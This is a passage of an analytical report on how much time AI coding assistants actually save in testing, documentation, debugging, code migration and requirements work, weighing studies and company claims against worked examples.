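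These experiments concern comments and apply only partly to other documents. In an API guide, an assistant can list the available requests and the errors they return, but it can't guarantee that a request will still work next year. In a pull request description, it can summarise which files changed, but reviewers can already see that. They would learn more from the reason for the change and the developer's failed attempts. An assistant that has only the changed code lacks that information, although an agent that did the work may have a record of its own failed attempts.

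Developers can check generated documentation fastest right after writing the code, when they still remember how everything works and can spot a wrong sentence almost at once. Someone who generates comments for a colleague's five-year-old code to avoid studying it still has to study it to check the comments.

### Extra output or fewer hours

Developers often skip tests and documentation when time is short. Generating a test that nobody would have written by hand adds output but doesn't save time, as with the log-file script mentioned earlier.

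Suppose a developer used to write 10 tests for each feature, at 12 minutes each. With an assistant, a test takes 5 minutes, and the developer now writes 30.

| | Tests | Minutes per test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 12 | 120 min |
| With the assistant | 30 | 5 | 150 min |
| The same 30 tests by hand | 30 | 12 | 360 min |

The assistant saves three and a half hours compared with writing all 30 tests by hand, but the developer was not doing that before, so testing now takes half an hour longer than it used to.

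Some evidence suggests that assistants lead developers to write extra tests. At Uber, about two thirds of the 29 engineers who answered a survey said that AI-assisted test generation encouraged them to add more tests. At the company that uses NL2Test, one team had no automated test cases of this kind before and now has 30. Another raised the coverage of its most important interfaces from 15 to 100 percent. The company counts 30 person-days saved every two weeks, but much of that may therefore be work its engineers hadn't been doing. Some of the saving is probably real, though, because people still wrote a large share of the company's new tests by hand even when use of the tool peaked.

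Extra tests can still be worth having. *TDFlow* (2025) summarises older studies of test-driven development, in which developers write the tests before the code. At IBM and Microsoft, this reduced defects per line of code by up to 90 percent but increased development time by up to 35 percent. In an experiment with 24 professionals, it took 16 percent more time. The extra time is one reason many teams don't work this way. If an assistant reduces this extra time, a team could produce much better software in the same number of hours, and might save time later because there are fewer bugs to fix.

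More tests aren't always better, because someone has to review each one and update it when the software changes. Some of Uber's engineers complained that generated tests were verbose and covered scenarios that didn't always apply.

A study could distinguish time savings from extra output by fixing the deliverables in advance. Each developer would list the tests and documents they plan to write for a task before being randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Both groups would complete their lists to the same standard, and the researchers would record the hours spent, including checking and repairs. Fewer hours in the group with the assistant would be a real saving. Developers could write more than they had planned but would record that time separately.

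To find out what the extra work is worth, the researchers would then follow the software for several months and count the bugs that reached customers and the hours spent fixing them. Ramler and colleagues gave participants a set amount of time and counted the bugs they found. The same exercise could instead measure how long each participant takes to find five bugs.

### When tests and documentation are good enough

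Meta's ACH guarantees that each test it proposes compiles, passes consistently and catches a fault that no existing test catches. A tool can check all of this automatically, but a person also has to check the expected results, as the 30-hour link example shows.

| Question about a test suite | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Are the expected results right? | Someone who knows the requirements reads them without looking at the code |
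| Does every agreed behaviour have a test? | Go through the issue line by line |
| Do the tests fail when the code is wrong? | Break the code on purpose or use a mutation tool |
| Are the results always the same? | Run the tests many times and in a different order |
| Is every test worth maintaining? | Delete those that would only fail together with another test |

A team with time for only one of these checks should check the expected results, because none of the others would have exposed the bug in the web shop's link. Coverage helps find gaps in the tests, but a team that rewards high coverage will probably get tests that do little besides raise it.

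The best way to check documentation is to have someone use it. A colleague who has never seen the interface should be able to send a working request using only the guide. Examples in the guide should run as written, and a tool can test them after every change so they don't go out of date. The developer who wrote the code should read every statement about what it does.

Documented reasons for a decision need a source, such as an issue, a customer's complaint or a person who remembers the decision. If the assistant supplies a reason that nobody on the team can trace, the developer should delete it or write that the reason is unknown.

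## Debugging, understanding old code and migrating it

Time savings on maintenance range from some of the largest to some of the smallest. Using AI agents, Google's engineers have moved a machine learning model to a new framework in about 2 hours instead of 16. But developers in the Berlin survey reported smaller savings on debugging than on any of the other five tasks.

Migration and debugging differ in how much developers know at the start. In a migration, which moves software to a new library, language version or type of processor, the team knows what has to change and can often check each change automatically. When developers start debugging, they don't know what is wrong, and finding out is often most of the work. Understanding unfamiliar code can resemble either, depending on whether the code contains the answer to the developer's question. When a live system fails, customers are waiting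 while the team looks for the cause, so elapsed time matters more than working time.

### Finding a fault

When debugging the web shop's reset link, the developer first tries to reproduce the fault, but the link works because the developer's own mail doesn't pass through the customer's mail filter. An assistant could write a script that repeats the attempt a hundred times, and the link would work every time. The support desk provides the useful clue that everyone affected works at the same company.

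The developer spent an afternoon in the logs locating the fault. An assistant with access to the same logs could search them in minutes and point out that something opened each failed link seconds after the email went out. It might also suggest a mail filter as the cause, a possibility the developer may never have come across.

The fix takes only a few lines, so an assistant can't save much time on it. An automated test can confirm the fix by opening a link twice and then saving a new password. But the team won't know whether the complaints have stopped until customers have tried the fix, which may take days. An assistant therefore helps most with locating a fault, as long as the evidence is in code or logs it can read.

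Timed studies of debugging are scarce, and none of the following used the agents of late 2026. The closest is *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), which compared an agent with a copilot, an assistant that offers chat or completes code. Its participants used copilots regularly. The agent reduced their effort and helped with some tasks they might not have finished otherwise, but they didn't always understand what it was doing. In debugging, that makes it hard to tell whether the agent has removed the cause or only hidden the symptom. The study doesn't show how either assistant compares with debugging by hand.

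*Time Travel* (2025) describes a tool based on git bisect, a standard method for finding the change that introduced a fault. The developer tests the version halfway between one that worked and one that doesn't to find out which half of the changes contains the fault, then repeats the process on that half. Searching 1,000 changes takes about ten tests. The tool adds a language model to the search and shows the developer the suspicious code with an explanation.

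Seven developers who didn't know the codebase each debugged one fault by hand and another with the tool. On average, they reported spending 45.6 percent less time debugging faults related to dependencies and parallel development when they used the tool. Fourteen attempts are too few to separate the tool's effect from differences between the developers and between the faults. The researchers also recruited from their own team and chose people who were keen to adopt new technology.

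In timed tasks, the SAP developers described earlier took significantly longer to debug than to code and were less likely to finish debugging, although Brandebusemeyer and colleagues had chosen coding-related tasks that should have been about equally demanding. Across all six kinds of task, developers who used only chat were more likely to finish than those without Copilot, while autocomplete made no clear difference. The developers also preferred chat for debugging, which makes sense because someone debugging needs to know which existing line is wrong, and autocomplete suggests the next line instead. The analysis doesn't show how much time Copilot saved on debugging alone.

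### When the diagnosis is plausible but wrong

Suppose the web shop's log shows "code already used", and the assistant concludes that customers are double-clicking the link. People do that, and it would explain the error, so the developer makes the page ignore a second click. A colleague reviews the change, and the team ships it in the next release. The same customers complain again four days later, still with the original problem, and the team has spent perhaps 90 minutes on the wrong fix.

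An automated test wouldn't necessarily have helped. An agent could write a test that clicks the link twice, fails before the change and passes after it. That would show that the change fixes the double-click failure, but not that double-clicking caused the customers' problem.

The developer would have done better to ask what else should be true if the diagnosis was right. If customers were double-clicking, both requests would come from the same network address. The developer could have found in five minutes that the log shows two different addresses.

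If 40 percent of the assistant's diagnoses are wrong and each wrong fix wastes 90 minutes, a developer who acts on them unchecked loses an average of 36 minutes per bug. A five-minute check that catches most of the wrong diagnoses would save much more time than it takes. If only 10 percent were wrong, the average loss would be nine minutes, and the check would still save time if it caught more than about half of the errors.

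### Understanding unfamiliar code

Developers often use assistants to understand code rather than write it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises a survey of 669 users of IBM's internal coding assistant, for whom this was the main use. On the whole, they felt the assistant made their work slightly faster and easier, but almost 43 percent felt it made them less effective.

Experiments on changing unfamiliar code usually time the whole task rather than just the part spent understanding the code. In one by Shihab and colleagues (2025), computing students used Copilot to work on an existing codebase. Gurgul and colleagues cite it as evidence that assistants speed up development without lowering code quality. This is encouraging for people new to a project, but students can finish a change sooner without understanding the code any better, as the tic-tac-toe experiment in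 the section on writing code showed.

In the Berlin survey, about 19 people reported saving more than three quarters of the time on unfamiliar or legacy code, while about seven reported no saving. With so few people, chance may explain part of this wide split, but several other explanations are also plausible.

One possible explanation is that some respondents already knew their old code well. Becker and colleagues found that early-2025 tools slowed down developers who had worked on their projects for years. But familiarity can't explain the answers about unfamiliar code.

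There is better evidence that the amount of code matters. In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote six of YouTube's machine learning models for a new framework. A language model then checked what share of the required elements each new version contained. A simple agent scored 59 and 66 percent on the two smallest models, which had about 1,000 lines each, including the code they depended on. On the two largest, with roughly 12,000 and 16,000 lines, it scored 22 and 9 percent. It usually got the overall structure right but left out details.

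This fits the earlier suggestion that some respondents were thinking of a single function and others of a large system. The evidence is indirect because the agents rewrote code rather than explaining it.

How people use the assistant probably matters too. When the researchers gave the agents detailed instructions and added a planner that traced dependencies between files and divided the work into steps, the scores on the two largest models rose to 59 and 65 percent. Most of the Berlin respondents used a chatbot in the browser, which may have access only to the code they paste into it.

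Finally, as with documentation, the reasons behind old code may not be written down, so the developer may have to ask someone who remembers them. The SAP developers said they turned to AI for feedback sooner than to their colleagues, but they didn't find its feedback more helpful for solving the problem. The survey had no question about what code people had in mind, so its results can't show which of these reasons matters most.

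### Making one change in many places

Google's advertising business gives every user, merchant and campaign a numeric ID. It originally stored many of these IDs in 32 bits, which allows values up to about 2.1 billion, and they were going to run out. Switching to 64 bits is difficult because the IDs appear in tens of thousands of places and other code depends on them indirectly. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that reads an ID's first bit. The function now has to read position 63 instead of 31, but searching for the ID's name won't show that the 31 has to change.

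Their system uses an index of Google's code to find places that refer to the number directly or through a few intermediate steps. A language model edits the files containing those places, following a short instruction that stays almost the same each time. Software then discards any edit that changes only the spacing, doesn't compile or fails a test. Developers make the missing changes by hand, review the rest and send everything to the owners of the code for approval.

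This kind of work suits an assistant because the team explains the task only once and automated checks catch many failures before anyone reads them. In a hypothetical example, preparing the instructions and checks takes 40 hours, after which each change takes 10 minutes of a developer's time instead of an hour.

| Number of changes | By hand | With the assistant, including preparation |
|---|---|---|
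| 20 | 20 hours | 43 hours |
| 48 | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| 600 | 600 hours | 140 hours |

If every place needs exactly the same edit, an ordinary script takes less effort than an AI assistant. In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) analysed 38,156 commits from Google's work to make its software run on Arm processors in addition to its existing ones. Conventional automation had produced 84 percent of them, and many of those changed a single line.

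The researchers also built an AI agent for the errors that such scripts can't handle. They tested it by undoing 245 past changes, and it repaired 30 percent of the resulting failures. It did best on problems such as broken tests and worst on those such as performance. The agent used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model, and the researchers didn't estimate how much time it would save.

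An assistant is most useful for code changes that share a purpose and are easy to describe but vary too much from place to place for a script to cover them all.

### What Google and Amazon counted

The companies that report large savings on migrations arrived at their figures in very different ways.

| Migration | Reported saving | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 32-bit to 64-bit numbers | 50% | Earlier migrations by hand | Estimate by the developers who did it |
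| Google, old to new Java time library | 89%, small groups of files only | Earlier work by hand | Estimate by technical leads |
| Google, machine learning models | 84% and 88% | The same two models migrated by hand | Approximate hours spent |
| Amazon, Java upgrades | From 50 developer-days to a few hours | A typical upgrade by hand | Amazon's own estimate |

In the first case, three developers migrated 39 kinds of number in twelve months. They didn't record their hours, and their feedback had helped develop the system. Ziftci and colleagues point out that the model produced 69 percent of the edits, measured in characters, which is roughly in line with the estimate. But that figure measures typing and leaves out the time people spent reading the result. About half of all the edits belonged to two kinds of number that needed a slow, careful release, which the system didn't help with.

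*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) also reports a 50 percent saving on this migration, so its figure isn't independent confirmation. The paper describes three other migrations. In one, Google updated 5,359 old test files in three months. The team limited weekly changes because engineers couldn't review them any faster. For the Java time library migration, the 89 percent applies only to small groups of files. Large groups, in which many files have to change together, were still causing problems. The last migration removed switches left over from old experiments, and the paper gives no time saving for it.

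The figures for the machine learning models are the most convincing, because their baseline is the time experts actually needed. Migrating one model took about 16 hours by hand and 2 with the agents, and migrating the other took 32 and 5. The shorter times include reviewing the code and repairing it until it was as good as the version migrated by hand. The agents also wrote unit tests, which the experts hadn't done.

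Two models are a small sample, and they may be the same two the researchers used to write the agents' instructions, which would have given the agents an unusual advantage. The hours cover only the coding part of the migration. Many of the models the system has migrated are not yet in use, so hidden errors could still add work. On small open-source models, experts estimated a saving of only about 41 percent, because there was less work to save and someone still had to read the generated code.

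Amazon reports by far the largest saving. In August 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that an AI tool had saved 4,500 developer-years on upgrades to Java 17, a newer version of the programming language, in a statement quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*, Amazon estimated this by counting the dependencies it had migrated (the outside components each application relies on) and assuming that a developer typically needs a day or more for each.

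Digiday puts the number of upgraded applications at 30,000. At 230 working days a year, 4,500 years would be about 35 days per application, which is in the same range as Jassy's 50 days for a typical upgrade. The total therefore isn't absurd, but it depends almost entirely on an assumption about how long the upgrades would have taken by hand.

The estimate also assumes that people would otherwise have done all of the upgrades. AWS describes the saving as work for over a thousand developers, which would take each of them up to four and a half years. Amazon upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months. Without the tool, Amazon might have upgraded many of them much later or not at all, so the tool probably freed far fewer hours than the estimate.

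The $260 million in the headline is a separate saving that comes from needing fewer computers, because the applications run more efficiently on Java 17. Amazon would have saved this money however it upgraded them, though probably not as soon.

### Whether AI-assisted code costs more later

Time saved on a new feature can be lost if the next developer finds the code harder to change. For example, if an assistant saves the web shop 40 minutes on the reset form, but each later change to the form takes 10 minutes longer, four changes cancel out the saving.

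Borg and colleagues tested whether using AI to write code affects how easily other developers can extend it later. First, 76 developers added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with AI. Then 75 other developers each received one of the resulting versions at random and extended it without AI. Almost all the participants were professionals.

Developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes on the second task, and the rest took 173. The difference could easily be chance, because its confidence interval runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. Inheriting AI-assisted code could therefore have halved the time or added about a fifth to it. The researchers also found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting code.

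This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that AI-assisted code is harmless in the long run. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second task submitted a valid solution. Many took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on participants' own estimates of their time. Code that is slightly too long may also not cause much trouble until it has built up over years, but the application was small and each version went through only one further round of changes.

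Developers did the first task a median of 31 percent faster with AI, but this comparison wasn't randomised because the researchers had chosen people who preferred working with AI for the AI group. Four developers in that group added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The two who added the most also got the highest scores for code quality. The score is an average over files, so a program can score well and still contain far more code than it needs.

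The trial took place in late 2024, before agents were common. Borg and colleagues also summarise a newer study by He and colleagues (2026), which compared 806 GitHub projects before and after they adopted Cursor. The projects produced much more code, but the code became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic quality checks. He and colleagues conclude that the early gains tend to give way to extra maintenance work. That is a reason for concern about agents, though complexity and warnings are only indirect signs of how long later changes take.

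### Live failures

If the web shop's checkout stops working, the team has to notice the failure, find the cause, get the shop running again and make sure that it stays up. An assistant can summarise error messages, compare the logs with those from before the failure and list recent changes that might have caused it. The SAP developers ranked root cause analysis (working out why something failed) second among the tasks they wanted AI to help with.

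Few studies have measured AI's effect on recovery time. Gurgul and colleagues list faster detection and resolution of problems among the reported benefits of AI in operation and maintenance, but give no times. Live failures are hard to study because they are rare and differ a lot, and few companies would randomly decide which teams may use their best tools while customers are waiting.

Even a much faster diagnosis may not shorten a failure by much. Suppose a new release breaks the checkout, and the team needs 10 minutes to notice, 30 to find the cause and 20 to write and publish a fix. An assistant that halves the diagnosis time reduces the total from 60 minutes to 45. But if the team instead restores the previous release, which takes 10 minutes, customers can pay again after 20 minutes, before anyone has found the cause.

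When Google moved programs to Arm processors, it monitored and managed them with software that didn't require a language model. If a program had a problem, such as crashing much more often than on the old processors, the software stopped running it on Arm, filed a bug report and tried again 30 days later. The program's owners could look for the cause in the meantime.

A faster diagnosis is more useful when the team has no change of its own to undo, for instance when the checkout fails because a payment company has changed its system without warning. The assistant can search the logs while a person phones the company. If its first suggestion is wrong, the team loses little time, provided it checks the suggestion before changing the shop's code.

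## Planning, requirements and design, and why they save less

Assistants can sometimes cut the time it takes to draft a specification by three quarters, as large a saving as many developers report for boilerplate. They save a much smaller share of time across the early phases as a whole, mainly because drafting is only a small part of the work. At the web shop, for example, several people have to agree on how long a reset link stays valid before anyone can write it down.

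Fewer studies have timed planning, requirements and design work than have timed coding. Most of them cover drafting, and almost none cover estimating effort or setting priorities.

### Finding out what people need

An assistant can prepare interview questions, transcribe the conversation, summarise the answers and even conduct the interview. For *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*, Steghöfer (2026) interviewed eight product owners at XITASO, a German software company with 240 employees, between December 2025 and April 2026. One of them used a bot that questions many people at once and sorts their answers by question. Technically experienced people accepted it readily, but others were hesitant. Such a bot saves the product owner time, but the people it questions still have to spend time answering.

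*Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (Hymel and Johnson, 2025) claims that a language model writes software requirements 720 times as fast as an expert. In the study, 50 people described software they wanted. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of requirements from a single prompt, and a freelancer did the same in one hour. The people who had described the software rated how well each list matched their idea, and they scored GPT-4's lists about 1.1 points higher than the freelancers' on a ten-point scale.

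The model's quality is impressive, but the 720-fold speedup means very little. It compares about five seconds with an hour, a limit the researchers chose themselves. If they had given the freelancers two hours, the model would have been 1,440 times as fast. The freelancers also weren't allowed to ask questions, which is most of what an expert does in this phase. Hymel and Johnson acknowledge that the real process usually takes weeks or months, with a lot of back and forth.

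Other experiments leave out the customer. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025), language models interviewed another language model that played the customer, and produced 13,958 user stories, which are short descriptions of something a user wants, such as "As a customer, I want to reset my password so that I can log in again". This shows how many stories models can write, but it does not show how long it takes to get an answer from a real person, such as a busy head of customer support.

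In *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation*, Salgado Neto, Araujo and de Souza Santos (2026) had two groups of three professionals discuss requirements for a room-booking system, one with an AI-supported platform and one without AI. A language model also wrote one document from the scenario alone and another from the transcript of the group without AI. Two specialists gave the highest ratings to documents that combined human discussion with AI writing. There was only one document per approach, so the ranking could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not measure how long each approach took. Still, the result fits a sensible division of labour in which people discuss the requirements and the assistant writes up what they said.

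### Drafting stories and specifications

The large savings are in writing things up. One XITASO product owner used to need eight hours to turn a spreadsheet into a backlog, the list of work a team plans to do, and now needs two. The time needed to assess a tender, a customer's formal invitation to bid for a project, fell from four hours to half an hour.

These are the product owners' own accounts, and much of the gain in the second is probably extra output rather than three and a half hours saved per tender. According to Steghöfer, the two people who handle tenders examine three to five in detail a day. At four hours each, that would have taken 12 to 20 hours a day on top of their other work, so they probably used to examine fewer.

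*A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026) reports an industrial case with better records. Fifteen specifications for connecting a company's software systems took 300 person-hours with a language model, compared with 793 by hand. The model saved 50 to 72.5 percent of the time on each document, and the documents passed formal approval. Experts had estimated the manual hours for four of them, but the average saving was about the same without those four.

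The 300 hours exclude the one-time work of writing the prompts, choosing examples and setting up the files. If that work had taken 200 hours, the saving across the fifteen documents would have been 37 percent instead of 62, and the company would have needed to write seven documents before it saved any time overall. As with Google's migrations, organisations that write many similar documents benefit more.

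In May 2024, McKinsey published an experiment with 40 product managers. Three groups worked through tasks from three phases of product development, with different access to AI tools in each phase. McKinsey's *AI fast-tracks software tasks* reports that "content-heavy" tasks, such as writing press releases and backlogs, took 70 minutes with AI tools instead of 116. "Content-light" tasks, such as gathering data for presentations, took 59 minutes instead of 69.

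| Work | By hand | With AI | Saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing one tender | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 88% | Product owner's account |
| Backlog from a spreadsheet | 8 hours | 2 hours | 75% | Product owner's account |
| Technical specification, average of 15 | 53 hours | 20 hours | 62% | Mostly recorded hours |
| Content-heavy product management | 116 minutes | 70 minutes | 40% | Experiment |

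The experiment shows the smallest saving, but it used the oldest tools. Its headline figure of 40 percent applies only to the content-heavy tasks. Across both kinds of task, the time fell by 30 percent, from 185 minutes to 129.

McKinsey's *How generative AI could accelerate software product time to market* reports that less experienced product managers worked faster but produced lower-quality work, while experienced ones kept their quality high. McKinsey suspects that junior managers can't yet review the output well, which would mean they should have spent some of the time they saved checking it.

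*From Reviews to Requirements* (2026) reports that the best models turned app reviews into user stories comparable to or slightly better than experts'. The paper concludes that teams could save a lot of time, but it compared the quality of the stories rather than the hours people spent on them. The models also struggled to avoid overlap between stories, so someone would still have to sort that out.

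### Finding gaps and contradictions

Assistants seem well suited to checking requirements. If the web shop's issue doesn't say how long the reset link stays valid, an assistant can point that out in seconds. It might also have flagged that the issue doesn't say what happens to a thief who is already logged in, because ending open sessions after a password change is a common security practice.

*Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who work with requirements rated AI as especially useful for finding inconsistent, unclear or incomplete requirements.

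*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports a less favourable result from an experiment in which participants looked for defects in requirements with and without ChatGPT. They took about the same time either way, and the researchers describe the overall effect on the inspection as negative.

A possible reason is that the inspector still has to read the requirements to judge whether the assistant's warnings are justified, and has to read the warnings too. An assistant may still be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise skip the check, but then it improves the requirements rather than saving time.

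### Estimates and priorities

The XITASO product owners still estimate effort and set priorities by hand, because their tools do neither reliably. There are no good measurements of how long either task takes.

An assistant can do some of the preparation. For the password reset, it could group a month of support messages by topic and count them, which might save the product manager an hour. But the reset may compete with a feature the sales team has promised to a large customer. The product manager has to weigh the two and defend the decision to whoever doesn't get their way.

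Effort has become harder to estimate in one respect, because the time a task takes now depends on how well an assistant handles it. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged this badly. An assistant that predicts hours from a team's past projects could also be wrong if the team did those projects with older tools or none.

### Choosing an architecture

An assistant can list several ways to store the reset codes, with the advantages of each, in less than a minute. The senior developer then has to choose, perhaps knowing that the shop plans to retire one of its databases next year.

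Research on this phase is mostly about quality. *Generative AI for Software Architecture* (2025), a literature review, found that generative AI was most often used to support decisions, but case studies far outnumbered experiments. *Impact and Implications of Generative AI for Enterprise Architects in Agile Environments* (2025), also a review, reports that models speed up producing documents and diagrams but are less useful for reasoning about an architecture from end to end. *Context Matters* (2026) studies how much background a model needs to draft architecture decision records, short documents that state what a team decided and why. Such a draft might save some typing, but the team has to make the decision first.

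The best timings come from a rather specialised kind of design. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), six people turned a description of an underwater robot into formal models, which are precise diagrams that software can analyse. This took them 278 to 510 minutes by hand and 20 to 42 minutes with the automated system, which was at least as accurate.

That is a saving of more than 90 percent, but much of the manual time went into learning. The participants had only a short tutorial for one of the notations, and one of them spent 240 minutes with its manual while building a single model. Someone who uses the notation every day would save less. The figures also exclude a final step that converts the models into text. Most importantly, the participants already had a description of what the robot had to do, so they were mainly translating requirements into a formal notation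 and didn't have to persuade a customer or a colleague.

### Prototypes in place of documents

Three of the eight product owners at XITASO used AI to make clickable pages from a description or a screenshot. They could create and change these pages during a conversation with the customer, while everyone watched. Steghöfer says this gives people something concrete to discuss, instead of an abstract description spread over several user stories.

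Building a prototype with an AI assistant could be more valuable than faster drafting because it may shorten the discussion. A support employee who sees a prototype of a web shop's password reset page might notice at once that customers won't understand the message about an expired link. In a written specification, the same problem could go unnoticed through two rounds of comments. The prototype can then replace the part of the specification that describes what the page looks like.

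A prototype can't replace the rest of the requirements, because nobody can tell from clicking through the page how long the link stays valid or whether old sessions end. A prototype that looks finished may also make a customer think the feature is nearly done. Steghöfer gives no times for prototyping, so it is unclear how many hours or meetings it saves.

### From a faster draft to a faster phase

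Suppose the web shop needs a specification for a new loyalty scheme. The product manager spends six hours interviewing people and four hours writing, then waits two weeks for the head of finance to approve it. With an AI assistant, writing and checking take one hour in total. The table assumes eight-hour days and no other delays.

| | By hand | With the assistant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 4 hours | 1 hour | 75% |
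| Interviews | 6 hours | 6 hours | 0% |
| **Working time** | **10 hours** | **7 hours** | **30%** |
| Waiting for approval | 80 office hours | 80 office hours | 0% |
| **Elapsed time** | **90 office hours** | **87 office hours** | **3%** |

All three percentages are correct, and a vendor, a product manager and a customer might each quote a different one. If the head of finance approved the specification in one week instead of two, that would save 40 office hours, more than ten times what the assistant saves. If the faster draft contained a mistake that sent it back for another two weeks, the loyalty scheme would start later than without AI.

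McKinsey estimates a similarly small effect on elapsed time. The savings in its experiment would bring a product to market about 5 percent sooner, or roughly nine days over a six-month development cycle. This estimate assumes that everyone else involved changes how they work to keep up with the product managers.

*Improving Productivity, Quality and Security*, from the research and advisory firm ISG, gives a figure that looks even lower, a "2-3% overall productivity gain in this phase". It attributes the gain to AI reducing the time for identifying stakeholders and documenting requirements by 20 to 30 percent. ISG cites its own research, including surveys and interviews, but doesn't show how it calculated the overall gain from the time savings.

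In its figures for other phases, dividing the overall gain by the saving on the tasks gives the same share at both ends of each range.

| Phase | Saving on the tasks | Overall gain | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and requirements | 20–30% | 2–3% | 10% |
| Design | 25–35% | 3.75–5.25% | 15% |
| Coding | 30–50% | 10.5–17.5% | 35% |

ISG therefore seems to have multiplied each saving by a fixed share. These shares look like a breakdown of effort across the whole lifecycle, with 10 percent for planning, 15 for design, 35 for coding and 40 for everything else. If so, the 2 to 3 percent is the gain for the whole project, and the gain within planning could be as high as 20 to 30 percent. ISG's wording suggests instead that the gain refers to the phase, which would mean that the tasks AI speeds up make up only 10 percent of planning, but this reading seems much less likely.

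Under this second reading, even an assistant that did all the planning instantly would add only 10 percent, so the low figure reflects the phase's small size more than how well AI handles it. The consultancy published no derivation for its estimate, so the figure shouldn't be quoted as a measurement under either reading.

### Testing the explanations

In the Berlin survey, only 18 percent of developers reported saving time on planning, and 43 percent on requirements analysis. There are at least six possible explanations for these low figures, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

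Much of the knowledge these phases need is in people's heads. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025), a study at an IT consulting company, provides direct evidence that this limits what an assistant can write. Every model missed certain user stories because the documents from the earlier interviews didn't contain the necessary information. The large savings described above are consistent with this, since the tender, the spreadsheet and the robot description were all written down before the assistant started.

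Some of the knowledge the assistant lacks has been written down, but the assistant can't access it. One XITASO product owner had to explain the project from scratch each time because the customer hadn't connected the assistant to its task-tracking system. Another said that generated stories were too generic because the assistant lacked context. Steghöfer considers such missing connections a bigger obstacle than the tools' abilities. A team can connect two systems much more easily than it can write down everything its members know.

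The need to meet and reach agreement is probably the main reason AI saves less time here, although nobody in these studies timed it. One product owner reported that AI hadn't changed how many rounds the team needs to discuss and revise its backlog. Another said that customer feedback can't be sped up at will. Practitioners surveyed by Hess and colleagues also saw more potential for harm when AI helps with trade-offs and building consensus than when it sorts requirements or looks for gaps. However, a third product owner found that AI clarified many ideas before the team met, which could make meetings shorter even if they are still needed.

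The lack of an automatic check doesn't fully explain the smaller savings, because it may prevent a team from handing over the whole phase but doesn't prevent large savings on drafting. No test can show that 30 minutes is the right limit for a reset link, so an agent can't keep trying until it gets the answer right, as it can with a pricing formula. People have to check the output, and one of the product owners caught a generated story in which users had to register every time they logged in. But people also had to check the fifteen technical specifications, which still took 62 percent less time.

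Teams may also discover mistakes in requirements late, when they take longer to fix. An assistant that saves three hours on a specification saves no time on average if it makes a 30-hour repair 10 percentage points more likely. Steghöfer warns that a product owner who works faster than the customer can respond may commit the team to the wrong requirements sooner. This risk is plausible, but none of these studies measured such repairs. The repairs also can't explain much of the low saving reported for planning, because developers would spend most of the repair time on coding and testing.

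People use AI less for some of these tasks. Hess and colleagues surveyed practitioners, mostly experienced ones in Europe, between November 2024 and March 2025. Of these, 66 percent had used AI to write specifications, 39 percent for validation, which includes checking requirements against what stakeholders need, and 14 percent to manage requirements, such as by tracking changes. Ethical and legal concerns were the most common reason for not using it. At XITASO, 8 of the 17 product owners were actively using AI, and some customers forbade it.

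Low use explains why few people report saving time, but not why those who do use AI would save little. People may also be avoiding AI for these tasks because it hasn't helped them. Use has probably grown since these figures were collected.

Surveys probably understate the time saved on this work, because most of them ask developers, who do little of it. Only four product owners answered the Berlin survey. People who do more of this work sound more positive. Product managers reported gains in McKinsey's experiment, and Hess and colleagues found that time savings were the benefit practitioners mentioned most often for gathering requirements. Product Focus, a site for product managers, reports that 97 percent say AI makes them more productive, but only 64 percent say it makes a difference where it counts. The choice of respondents can't fully explain the low figures, though, because planning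 also ranked low in the international survey by Giray and colleagues, which included many managers.

### Signs of larger gains

Some of the most advanced users do a lot of their planning with AI. *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (Kam, Miller and colleagues, 2025) lists 75 tasks that developers use AI for, compiled with 21 developers, 13 of them at Google. Of these tasks, 58 belonged at least partly to planning and 42 at least partly to coding. The planning tasks included summarising user feedback, studying competitors' products and comparing technical solutions.

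This shows that AI has many uses before coding starts, but not that it saves more time there. The researchers counted kinds of task, so one that takes five minutes a month counts as much as one that takes two hours a day. They also defined planning broadly enough to include deciding which live problems to deal with first. They chose the eight developers from outside Google partly because AI had already changed their work in a major way.

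One of these developers described using the time AI saved to look for a better solution instead of stopping at the first one. That time may be well spent, but planning then takes as long as before, and a survey that measures only time would miss the benefit.

The literature review by Gurgul and colleagues also contradicts their own survey. It reports "considerable productivity gains" in planning, including faster project set-up and better alignment between technical teams and management. The review cites three works for this. One, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is about AI in customer support chats, not software planning. The titles of the other two refer to expert perspectives and employee perceptions, which suggests they report opinions rather than timed work.

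The survey is weak evidence on planning too, but the review doesn't outweigh it. The better evidence for gains in planning comes from recorded and timed drafting work, but drafting is only part of the phase.

### Whether agents create specification work

A developer can tell a colleague to "add a password reset like the one in the old shop", and the colleague can work out the rest with common sense and a few questions. An agent may need to be told which email template to use, what the page should show for an unknown address and which sessions to end. Writing this down takes time that developers didn't spend when instructing a colleague.

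Kam and colleagues describe a six-step workflow that advanced users follow when they work with AI. In the first two steps, the developer gathers the information the tool needs and then states the need, the context, the problem and the desired outcome. In later steps, the developer checks the result and gives the tool more context, often several times. The researchers didn't time these steps, so their study doesn't show how much time they add.

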